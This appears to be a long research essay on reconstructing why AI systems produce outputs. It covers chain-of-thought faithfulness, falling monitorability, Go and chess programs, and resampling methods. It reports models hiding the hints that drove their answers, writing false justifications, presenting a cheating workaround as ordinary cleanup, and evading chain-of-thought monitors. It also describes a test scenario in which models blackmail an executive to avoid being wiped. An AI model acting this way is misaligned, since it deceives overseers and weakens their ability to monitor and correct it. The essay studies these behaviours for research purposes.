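In one experiment from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models several solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on a new question, but their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this result rules out the simple picture in which the question leads to the chain of thought and the chain alone leads to the answer.

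Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with one of six kinds of hint, such as an expert's opinion or a leaked answer key. When the hint changed the answer, Claude's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it.

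The same researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints, but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026) reports that they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers instead. Someone reconstructing a decision is considerably worse off with a false justification than with none.

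Young repeated the main test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to that answer after receiving a text hint. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7 per cent of the chains in those cases as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

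Young also counted acknowledgements in a second way, searching for keywords and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this option was correct | 53.9% | 97.3% |
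| Data attached to the question listed this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone without authorisation had found this option in the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the professor results, the keyword search accepts any chain that mentions what the professor believes, whereas Claude judged whether the argument depended on it. The 43-point gap suggests that many chains mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the professor's answer as if the opinion had made no difference.

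The method matters just as much when comparing studies. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Anthropic's. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, how the judge defined an acknowledgement, and possibly updates to the model. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means very little. The ranking of the hints by Claude's count is more informative, since models mentioned improper sources of information more readily than social pressure. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. Models may tend to write about an influence when it looks like a problem, and an investigator should not expect to read about the ordinary ones.

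Unfaithful chains also turn up without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary yes-or-no questions and looked for contradictions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A. If it supports each answer with a sensible-looking argument, at least one of those arguments cannot be the whole reason for its answer. Reasoning models did better than others on such tests, but not perfectly.

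Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers conclude too much when the written steps leave out a hint. A network computes many things in parallel, and no short narrative could include them all. A hint can also shape the written steps without appearing in them, and those steps may still be the ones that led to the answer. For some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed under other measures of faithfulness, according to Exame.

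This is a fair objection to calling such chains useless, but it helps an investigator less than it might seem. Suppose a program that assists a doctor recommends a drug because a patient asked for it, and writes three sound pharmacological reasons. Those reasons may well have helped produce the recommendation, but the investigator still needs to know about the request to tell whether the program would have recommended the same drug to another patient.

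### Tasks that are too hard without writing

The hints in these experiments also take no effort to use, since a model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) therefore tested what happens when a hint takes work to use.

METR replaced the multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing, with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. It chose problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, so a correct answer after a clue almost certainly came from the clue. The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a note in a program's history that gave the answer as the length of a certain piece of text plus 4,002.

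They also measured how well each model could work out a clue without a chain of thought. They called a clue trivial if the model gave the right solution a probability of at least 99 per cent, and said it required a chain of thought if the probability was 1 per cent or less. The three clues they had copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model they tested.

METR had 21,272 runs in which the model needed to write out its reasoning to use the clue. Only three of the chains plausibly left out both the reasoning and the use of a clue, and METR thinks those three may be labelling errors. Under the relaxed standard used for this result, a chain passes if it contains every major step, even if it misstates where the steps came from. In one of METR's made-up examples, the model says it saw a multiplication in a dream and then carries it out correctly. On the stricter test of whether the chain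 mentioned the clue, models were unreliable even with hard clues.

The researchers then gave the problem, the chain and the answer to a second model, without the clue, and asked whether the first model had really solved the problem. The second model caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue, and about 99 per cent even when the clue was trivial. A chain that jumps to the right answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious whether or not it mentions a clue.

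The detector also wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of honest solutions, which matters a lot if cheating is rare. If 100 runs in 100,000 used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and raise nearly 3,800 false alarms. Investigating one output that already looks wrong is much easier than searching through every output. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85 per cent of the time.

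Even so, METR's argument seems right. In practice, it means that a chain of thought is the best evidence of how a model reached its output when the model could not have produced that output without it. Investigators can test this by making the model answer immediately. The rule's weakness is that a model's successor may no longer need to write out its steps.

### The fall in monitorability

A reader can detect something important in a chain of thought even if it is not faithful in every respect. Researchers call this more modest property monitorability. OpenAI measures it by having one model perform a task while a second, the monitor, reads part of the record and answers a question about what happened, such as whether a hint affected the answer. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues (2025) score the monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent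 cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the innocent ones.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring a model's chain of thought could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. But Korbak and colleagues had already warned that this advantage might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

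OpenAI reported a substantial decrease with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), most of the gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from Astra writing shorter chains, including more that are empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of the same length, much of the difference disappeared, especially among long chains.

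In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chains of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so the answer could be more informative than the reasoning. In programming tasks that could only be passed by cheating, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol more plainly described bypassing a rule.

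Astra can also do much more without a chain. UK government tests suggest that the length of task it can manage without writing out steps, measured by how long a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. METR's reassuring result therefore applies to fewer outputs.

OpenAI also tests what it calls controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. A low score is reassuring because it suggests that the model cannot easily disguise its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) reported low scores in March. Six months later, in chains of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5.

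In one example, Astra had to identify an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something unrelated. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct name. This is a very clear case of written text that doesn't describe the computation behind an answer, though recalling a name takes little reasoning. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text when a task requires written reasoning. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI says it generally respects restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

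OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, links models' ability to reason without writing to some architectural changes and to better text prediction before any reinforcement learning. It finds that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give models more control over their chains of thought. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The business magazine Inc. Russia adds that in some of the tests, models with more control over their chains were no better at evading monitors.

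The decline is partly due to cost. Inc. Russia also recounts earlier OpenAI work in which a smaller model with a long chain of reasoning sometimes matched a larger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power for the same result, so a company serving millions of requests has a reason to choose the larger one.

Training may reverse some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded a model for writing chains that reduce a reader's uncertainty about its output. They tested this on three models whose chains had become less useful, including one that had learned to compress them, and monitorability improved in every case. However, a reader can sometimes predict an output from a chain that omits its cause. If a hint leads a model to answer (C) and the chain contains a persuasive argument for (C), a reader can predict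 the answer correctly and still be wrong about why the model chose it.

Reading a persuasive chain of thought may even make violations harder to spot. Exame describes a simulated security exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute used a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not published the number of cases or explained the result, so it may not hold elsewhere, and it conflicts with the company's earlier findings. The institute suspects that models from the same family share blind spots. The result is also consistent with the Hugging Face investigation, where AI assistants tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read.

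The trend seems to be continuing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki, whose company relies on the method more than most, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". In November he proposed that developers agree on limits to further scaling until they reach a milestone such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

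### Summaries and shorthand

Most people who want to explain a model's output never see its chain of thought, because companies commonly show users only a summary or the answer. In Young's experiment, a rough keyword count found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress what they know. The explanation may be simpler, since the prompt asked for exactly one option and so gave little reason for the answer to include anything else. Either way, someone who saw only the answers would have missed most of the evidence.

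A summary should preserve more, but it adds another account that could be wrong. The program that writes it selects what to include and can easily drop a single clause about a hint. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, a reader can't tell whether the model or the summary left it out.

Even professional evaluators have limited access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days and could see its chain of thought for two of them. It had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because it could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the AI Security Institute to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

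The raw text can be hard going too. Training that rewards only correct answers has no use for articles, full sentences or words that a reader would recognise. In a question from the Astra system card, some particles reach a wall one-third of the time, and the model must find how much faster they would have to travel for two-thirds to arrive. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol wrote only:

20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2→(A)

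The line contains everything needed to check the arithmetic, but it doesn't explain that the logarithms come from exponential decay. A physicist will see this, but most readers will not. The example is somewhat unfair, because the model was probably avoiding letters in response to an odd instruction about capitals. This sort of shorthand is harmless as long as somebody can expand it. Researchers can check their expansion with the paraphrase test, in which they rewrite the chain in full sentences and give it back to the model. If the model's accuracy falls, the rewrite has missed something.

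### Reasoning without words

A model can also take more steps without writing them down. An ordinary language model passes numbers through each of its layers once to produce a token. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes them through some of its layers several times. Suppose a network has 60 layers and sends its numbers through 40 of them three extra times. It then performs 180 layers of computation for each token instead of 60.

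Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used this method in part of Astra to make it more efficient, and that safety experts were alarmed. It is not clear how much of Astra's decline the loops explain. Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes about machine learning, questions whether they have anything to do with rumours that the model hides its reasoning. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture is not the reason Astra has more control over its chains. The loops may still help Astra manage without written chains, and OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without writing.

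A more radical design would drop the words and feed the network's activations back in as the input for the next step. The model would no longer have to reduce each intermediate result to a token, so it could carry more information from one step to the next. The tests in which researchers cut, corrupt or reword a chain would not work on this design without changes. Operators could still save the activations, but an investigator would have to work out what they represent before knowing what to change.

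## Alternatives that a system considered and rejected

People who ask why a machine produced an output usually have an alternative in mind. A patient may ask why a program recommended surgery rather than physiotherapy, or why it recommended surgery now rather than next year, and these questions could have very different answers. In *Contrastive Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (1990) argued that a good answer identifies a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the other case. He gave the example of paresis, a rare late effect of syphilis. If Jones had syphilis and Smith did not, this explains why Jones rather than Smith developed paresis, even though most people with syphilis never do. It would not explain why Jones developed it rather than someone else who also had syphilis.

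Tim Miller (2019) reviewed research from philosophy and psychology in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that people who ask for an explanation generally want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't name the alternative. He also found that people expect one or two causes rather than a complete list. If a program labels a picture as a spider, someone who expected a beetle may only need to hear that the animal has eight legs instead of six.

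Explaining why a system chose one output over another can make reconstruction easier, because a reader only has to follow the computations that separate the two. But such a contrastive explanation needs information about the rejected output, and most records contain only what happened. Go programs are a partial exception, since they evaluate many moves before choosing one and can save the results.

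### How a Go program compares moves

Programs like AlphaGo explore moves using Monte Carlo tree search. First, a network gives each legal move a prior, a probability reflecting how promising the move looks before any search. The program then makes hundreds or thousands of visits to the search tree. On each visit, it follows one line, a sequence of moves and replies from the current position, until it reaches a position it has not examined before. The value network estimates the chance of winning from there, and the program includes this estimate in the average for every move on the line. The original AlphaGo also used the results of quick simulated games, which later programs dropped.

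At each step along the line, the program picks the move with the largest value of

Q + c·P·√N_total / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average value so far, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the move's prior, N is the number of visits it has received, and N_total is the number of visits to all the moves available in that position. Developers choose the constant c, and a higher value makes the program explore more widely. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves with a high prior but few visits. The bonus shrinks as a move's visits accumulate, so further visits depend increasingly on its average value.

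Suppose that c is 1.5 and the program has made 800 visits, all to moves A, B and C and none to a fourth move, D.

| Move | Prior (P) | Visits (N) | Average value (Q) | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 620 | 0.56 | 0.041 | 0.601 |
| B | 0.25 | 150 | 0.52 | 0.070 | 0.590 |
| C | 0.12 | 30 | 0.41 | 0.164 | 0.574 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | none | 0.042 | 0.042 |

The square root of 800 is about 28.3, so A's bonus is 1.5 × 0.60 × 28.3 / 621, or 0.041. A has the highest total and gets the next visit. If the averages stayed the same, A would get about 140 more visits before its bonus fell enough for the program to return to B. When the search ends, programs of this kind generally play the most-visited move, which here is A.

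Someone who asks why the program played A rather than B can learn a lot from the saved tree. It contains the program's estimated chances of winning, 56 per cent after A and 52 per cent after B, and the lines of play behind those estimates. It might show that after B the opponent usually cuts two groups of stones apart, and that after A the same cut fails. A player can check that on a board without knowing anything about neural networks.

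The tree contains no such information about D, only its prior of 0.001, which explains why the program never searched the move but not what is wrong with it. If the program counts an unvisited move as worth 0, it would not try D until the search had made about 140,000 visits. An investigator can make the program play D and search from there, but this is a new computation. It shows what the program would have found, and D might turn out to be better than A. Lee Sedol's move 78 may have been a similar case, though there the neglected move was the opponent's. If the odds of 1 in 10,000 that Google gave for it came from AlphaGo's own network, AlphaGo had probably spent very little time on that reply.

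Even for A and B, the explanation stops at the end of each line, where the value network gives a number but no reason. The missing reason hardly matters for a capture ten moves away, which the tree probably contains, but it matters a great deal for a move like AlphaGo's move 37, because the search would probably end long before the benefits that KataGo's developer describes appeared on the board. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes an attempt to get further by comparing chosen lines with rejected ones to find new concepts.

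### What Go professionals learned

Whether people can use this information is partly an empirical question. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) studied 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean Go professionals in 30,995 matches between January 2014 and March 2020. It divided the matches into three periods. Until March 2016, professionals had only human games to learn from. After AlphaGo beat Lee, they could see a much stronger player's moves but had to guess what else it had considered. The third period began on 25 October 2017 with the release of Leela Zero, a free program that displays its candidate moves, an estimated chance of winning for each, and the moves it expects to follow.

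For every position, Shin and colleagues asked Leela Zero what it would have played. They then calculated what they call the Human-AI Gap:

Gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move)

V is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. In the example above, if the program would have played A and the professional played B, the gap is 56 minus 52, or 4 percentage points. If both choose the same move, the gap is zero. Over the whole data set, the average gap was 3.52 points and the median was 1.68, so a minority of large mistakes accounts for much of the average.

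The gap barely changed after AlphaGo's victory. It narrowed markedly after Leela Zero's release, but only in each player's first 50 moves. From their 51st move to their 140th, professionals in 2018 and 2019 did no better than those in 2014 and 2015.

Other things could have changed in late 2017, so Shin and colleagues looked for professionals who could not use the new programs. South Korea requires its male citizens to serve 18 to 24 months in the military, and some players were away for at least six months. The researchers estimated the gap month by month for the two groups, adjusting for lasting differences in skill between players. Among players with access to the programs, most of the monthly changes before Leela Zero were too small to distinguish from chance, and most of those afterwards were clear improvements. Among soldiers, only one monthly change in the entire period could be distinguished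 from chance.

The soldiers' results are weaker evidence than they look. Only some of the 357 players were serving at any one time, so they played fewer matches and a real improvement would be harder to detect. Soldiers also differed from other professionals in more than their access to software. They could play in a tournament at most once a month, and most could leave their base only briefly every other month. Professionals who hardly play or study might not improve even with access to the software.

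Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the program's "reasoning processes" rather than from its actions. This may claim too much, because the display shows candidates, numbers and continuations, but not reasons. The two programs also differed in how players could use them. AlphaGo's games were a fixed collection that DeepMind had chosen to publish, while anyone with a good computer could use Leela Zero to analyze any position as often as they liked, including one from a game they had just lost.

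Players' lack of progress in the middle game is probably the most informative result for reconstruction. Shin and colleagues suggest that middle-game positions are too complex, and vary too much between matches, for players to discover or learn new strategies. Opening positions recur, so a player can memorise and reproduce the program's moves. In the middle game, a player would have to understand why the program rated one move above another well enough to apply the reason to a position new to both. Professionals do not seem to have managed this by early 2020, although they had been able to see the rejected alternatives for more than two years.

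### Practice and feedback as a rival explanation

If KataGo's developer is right that players have learned mainly from feedback, the programs help in the way a strong practice opponent does, and players would have improved just as much without seeing any of the moves the programs considered and rejected.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They analysed 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from several countries in games played from 2015 to 2019, concentrating on the first thirty moves of each game. They compared moves before and after February 2017, when an update gave Leela, a program that came before Leela Zero, a method similar to AlphaGo's. Before the update, each move was on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30.5 per cent.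 Shin and colleagues assume that players could see only AlphaGo's moves during a period that includes this update, so some of the slight improvement they found in that period may be due to Leela.

Choi and colleagues tested the effect of practice by looking at the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program much weaker than professionals. They found no improvement afterwards and concluded that extra practice against a computer was not enough. The test is not very demanding, because Crazy Stone had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength based on results) of just under 2,000, against about 3,800 for the best humans. With that gap, it would win about one game in 30,000 against them. Professionals had no reason to practise against it, so its release does not show whether practising against a program stronger than they are would help.

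Some other evidence supports the feedback explanation. Choi and colleagues write that these programs do not explain why a choice is better and only indicate whether it is good or poor. They quote Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, who said that the programs teach by showing an accurate chance of winning for each move, so a drop from 60 to 40 per cent means the move was an error. He also described looking at the suggested moves and predicting his opponents' openings, so he used the alternatives too. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that serious players now use the programs both to learn and to review their games, which makes the effects hard to separate.

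In the data of Choi and colleagues, players increasingly chose the move the program ranked first. The share of such moves rose by 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones, compared with 1.8 points for moves anywhere in the program's top five. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a similar change in a much longer series of matches, covering 300 years, with a steep rise in agreement from 2017. Players who learned only which of their own moves were bad would avoid those moves, but might not settle on the one the program ranked first. The change therefore suggests that players used the candidates on the screen, though some may simply have copied the first one.

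Shin later took part in a larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), which used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, the study found that moves nobody had played before became associated with better decisions once the new programs were available. This is some evidence that players were not only imitating other people, but they could have copied the new moves from a program, so the study leaves open how the programs helped.

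The improvement also faded as games went on. Choi and colleagues estimate that younger players gained 0.203 percentage points per move more than older players over the first 30 moves of a game, but only 0.050 points over the first 180. If every game lasted that long, the extra gain on moves 31 to 180 would be about 0.02 points per move, a tenth of what it was in the opening. They think the opening offers more to learn because players have so many possible moves, and that later positions are easier to judge. This is hard to reconcile with the Korean data, in which the gap between professionals and the program was largest between each player's 31st and 60th moves, so players still had plenty to learn at that stage. Shin and colleagues' explanation fits better.

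All of these studies use a Go program to grade the players, so a player who only imitates programs will appear to improve. Game results are a useful check. Younger players, who gained the most by the program's measure, won 53.1 per cent of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016 and 58.5 per cent from 2017 to 2019. After allowing for other differences between the players, Choi and colleagues put the increase at 2.4 percentage points, which suggests that the improvement is real but modest.

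An experiment could distinguish between these explanations better than any of these records. Researchers could split players into three groups and show all of them how each of their own moves changed their chance of winning. The second group would also see the candidate moves, and the third would see the candidate moves and their continuations. Researchers could then test all three groups on unfamiliar middle-game positions. If the second and third groups did no better than the first, they would have learned little from seeing the rejected alternatives.

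### Restarting a chain of thought

An ordinary language model produces no search tree, because it picks each token without exploring where the alternatives would lead. Investigators can explore them afterwards by resampling. They keep a chain of thought up to a chosen point, delete the rest and have the model continue from there many times. The model picks tokens partly at random, so the continuations differ, and the answers may too.

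In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences in a model's reasoning that most affect its answer. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. In the second set, the model sometimes wrote much the same sentence again, so they kept only the continuations whose new sentence had a different meaning. They then compared how often each answer appeared in the two sets.

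Suppose the model answers X in 80 per cent of the continuations that keep a sentence and Y in the other 20 per cent. When the model writes something else instead, X and Y each appear half the time. The researchers measure the difference between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance = Σ p′(a) × ln(p′(a) / p(a))

Here p(a) is the share of answer a with the sentence, p′(a) is its share without the sentence, and the sum covers all the answers. In this case the score is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. A sentence that didn't change the shares would score zero.

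Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's reasoning began with the claim that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. The share of continuations that reached the correct answer fell steadily from the 6th sentence to the 12th, then rose sharply at the 13th, where the model switched to converting the number to decimal first. It then calculated that the number is 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, and later identified why its first answer was wrong.

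The 13th sentence contains no result, so the truncation test misses its importance. In general, truncation made calculations look most important, whereas resampling gave more weight to sentences in which the model made a plan or doubted what it had written. Many of the calculations follow almost automatically once the model has chosen its plan, so that choice better explains why the model answered 19 rather than 20.

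Bogdan and colleagues examined each chain only up to the point where the model settled, after which more than 98 per cent of continuations gave the same answer. Text after that point may still be accurate, but it cannot explain the choice. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) argues that models reach their decisions early and justify them afterwards. When they do, an investigator can save much reading by finding the point of decision first.

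### Reasons that make no difference

After an investigator removes an idea from a model's reasoning, the model may write it again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until the idea did not reappear in the rest of the chain. They counted the attempts this took and compared answers only in continuations where the idea never came back.

Macar and colleagues tried the method on a well-known test scenario in which a model acts as a company's AI assistant. It reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their chains of thought contain statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." In all four models tested, such statements disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them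 hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003, compared with 0.22 in the invented example above. These results cast doubt on the natural conclusion that the model blackmailed the executive to save itself.

Sentences that set out the plan mattered more. This is partly expected, since a model that never again writes anything resembling a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to threaten him. The self-preservation result is more surprising and more useful, because it shows that a reason can appear in the chain, sound like a motive and have almost no effect. Macar and colleagues note that it does not settle whether the models had some tendency towards self-preservation. They examined only the text, and the tendency could exist in the network without depending on any sentence.

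The researchers also compared different ways of changing a chain of thought. When they inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, or sentences from other chains, the effects clustered near zero. When the model itself generated sentences expressing the same doubts from the same preceding text, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail was eliminated. The model often ignored inserted text or soon overrode it. Tests that insert an error by hand may therefore understate how much a model depends on its written steps.

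*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning chains of three models and compared 30,000 of the answers with 15,000 ordinary ones, counting how often an expected item was missing. The inserted text shaped the answers, but the models did not report its influence. Comparing answers with and without the inserted text is therefore a better way to learn why a model left something out than asking it.

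#### Influences that the text omits

Resampling can also locate an influence that a chain never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected chains that followed the hint without acknowledging it. They then copied the opening sentences of each chain into a version of the question without the hint, and let the model continue. The model became more likely to give the professor's answer as they included more of the chain, which suggests that the hint had not acted only at the end. This likelihood usually rose without a sudden jump at any one sentence.

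Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The hint slightly altered many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. With a hint, the models wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's argument that written steps can carry a hint's influence without mentioning it. An investigator who looks for a single false sentence in such a chain may therefore not find one. They would do better to compare the chain with ones the model writes without the hint.

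An experiment on job applications shows why the choice of comparison matters. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, the same résumé under different names and asked whether to interview the candidate. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified made a rejection much more likely. Surprisingly, sentences noting that the candidate spoke two languages did too, apparently because this was irrelevant to the job. A rejected candidate could therefore receive a true but incomplete contrastive explanation, that the model rated them as overqualified.

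The names also affected which remarks the model made. On average, differences in the sentences accounted for 77.5 per cent of the difference in decisions between candidates with names typical of Black women and candidates with names typical of White men. The relationship was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The chains almost never mention ethnicity or gender. Nobody could detect this effect from a single rejection, because the relevant alternative is the decision about the same person with another name, not merely an acceptance.

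### What the model could have written

A continuation obtained by resampling is a rejected alternative in a weaker sense than move B in the Go example. The program had visited B 150 times and given it a value before choosing A. When a language model recommends one drug and, on resampling, recommends another in 25 runs out of 100, the investigator learns that the second drug was a likely output, but the model may never have compared the two in the original run. The token probabilities from that run are closer to a Go program's priors than to the values it computes by searching. At best they show that the model gave a certain word a fair chance, not what would have followed it.

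The share of each alternative also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at a temperature of 1, those become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent at 0.5. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so there are no alternatives to study. Bogdan and colleagues used 0.6 and Macar and colleagues 0.7. Both are reasonable for research, but someone reconstructing a real decision should use the system's setting at the time, which the record may not include.

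Resampling also takes a lot of computation. The chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. If each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces, restarting one chain 100 times at every sentence produces around 30 million tokens. The total grows roughly with the square of the chain's length, so a transcript of two million tokens would require nearly 7 trillion. Macar and colleagues consider the method more suitable for later analysis than for live monitoring, and expect that choosing the restart points carefully would reduce the computation needed.

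Agents pose a further difficulty because their actions change the systems around them. To rerun one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face from the halfway point, an investigator would need a copy of everything the agent could reach at that moment, including the other agents. The investigator would also need the model, which OpenAI had deactivated.

Sometimes a model writes down an alternative and gives a reason for rejecting it. This is better evidence that the option played a part in the original run, and an investigator can remove the stated reason and check whether the model's choice changes. If the text does not mention an alternative, resampling cannot show whether the network was computing it during the original run. Researchers would have to examine the activations, which can hold candidate words that the model never writes.

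## Intermediate steps inside the network

A network's activations can contain intermediate steps that never appear in its output, but they are hard to read. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program usually known as Leela, has a small network by today's standards, with 109 million parameters in 15 layers. Each layer produces 768 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, so a single position produces over 737,000 unlabeled numbers.

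Researchers who suspect what a network is computing can look for it with a probe, a small model trained to predict it from the network's activations. If they don't know what to look for, they can split the activations into simpler components and find out which inputs activate each one. Either way, they then need to change the activations and check whether the output changes, because a network can contain information without using it.

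### Looking ahead in chess

Like AlphaGo, Leela normally combines a network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network alone picks a move after a single pass through its layers. It still plays very well, with a rating of over 2,600 on the chess website Lichess, but it leaves no search tree to inspect. It might rely on rules of thumb about the current position, such as that attacking two pieces at once with a knight is often good, or it might work out where its moves lead.

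The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move. They discarded puzzles that a weaver version of Leela could solve or that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about h4 before the knight has moved.

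Jenner and colleagues trained a probe on the activations in a late layer, and it correctly identified the square where the third move would land 92 per cent of the time. A probe can sometimes compute the answer itself, so they trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters, and it was correct only 15 per cent of the time. The trained network's activations therefore carry information about the third move, though this doesn't show that the network uses it.

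To test that, they used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece missing. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, so that simple rules of thumb would mostly ignore them. Then they copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how far this lowered the log odds of the right move:

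log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Patching the square where the third move lands, in layer 10, lowered the log odds that the network gives the move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. By comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to only 37 per cent.

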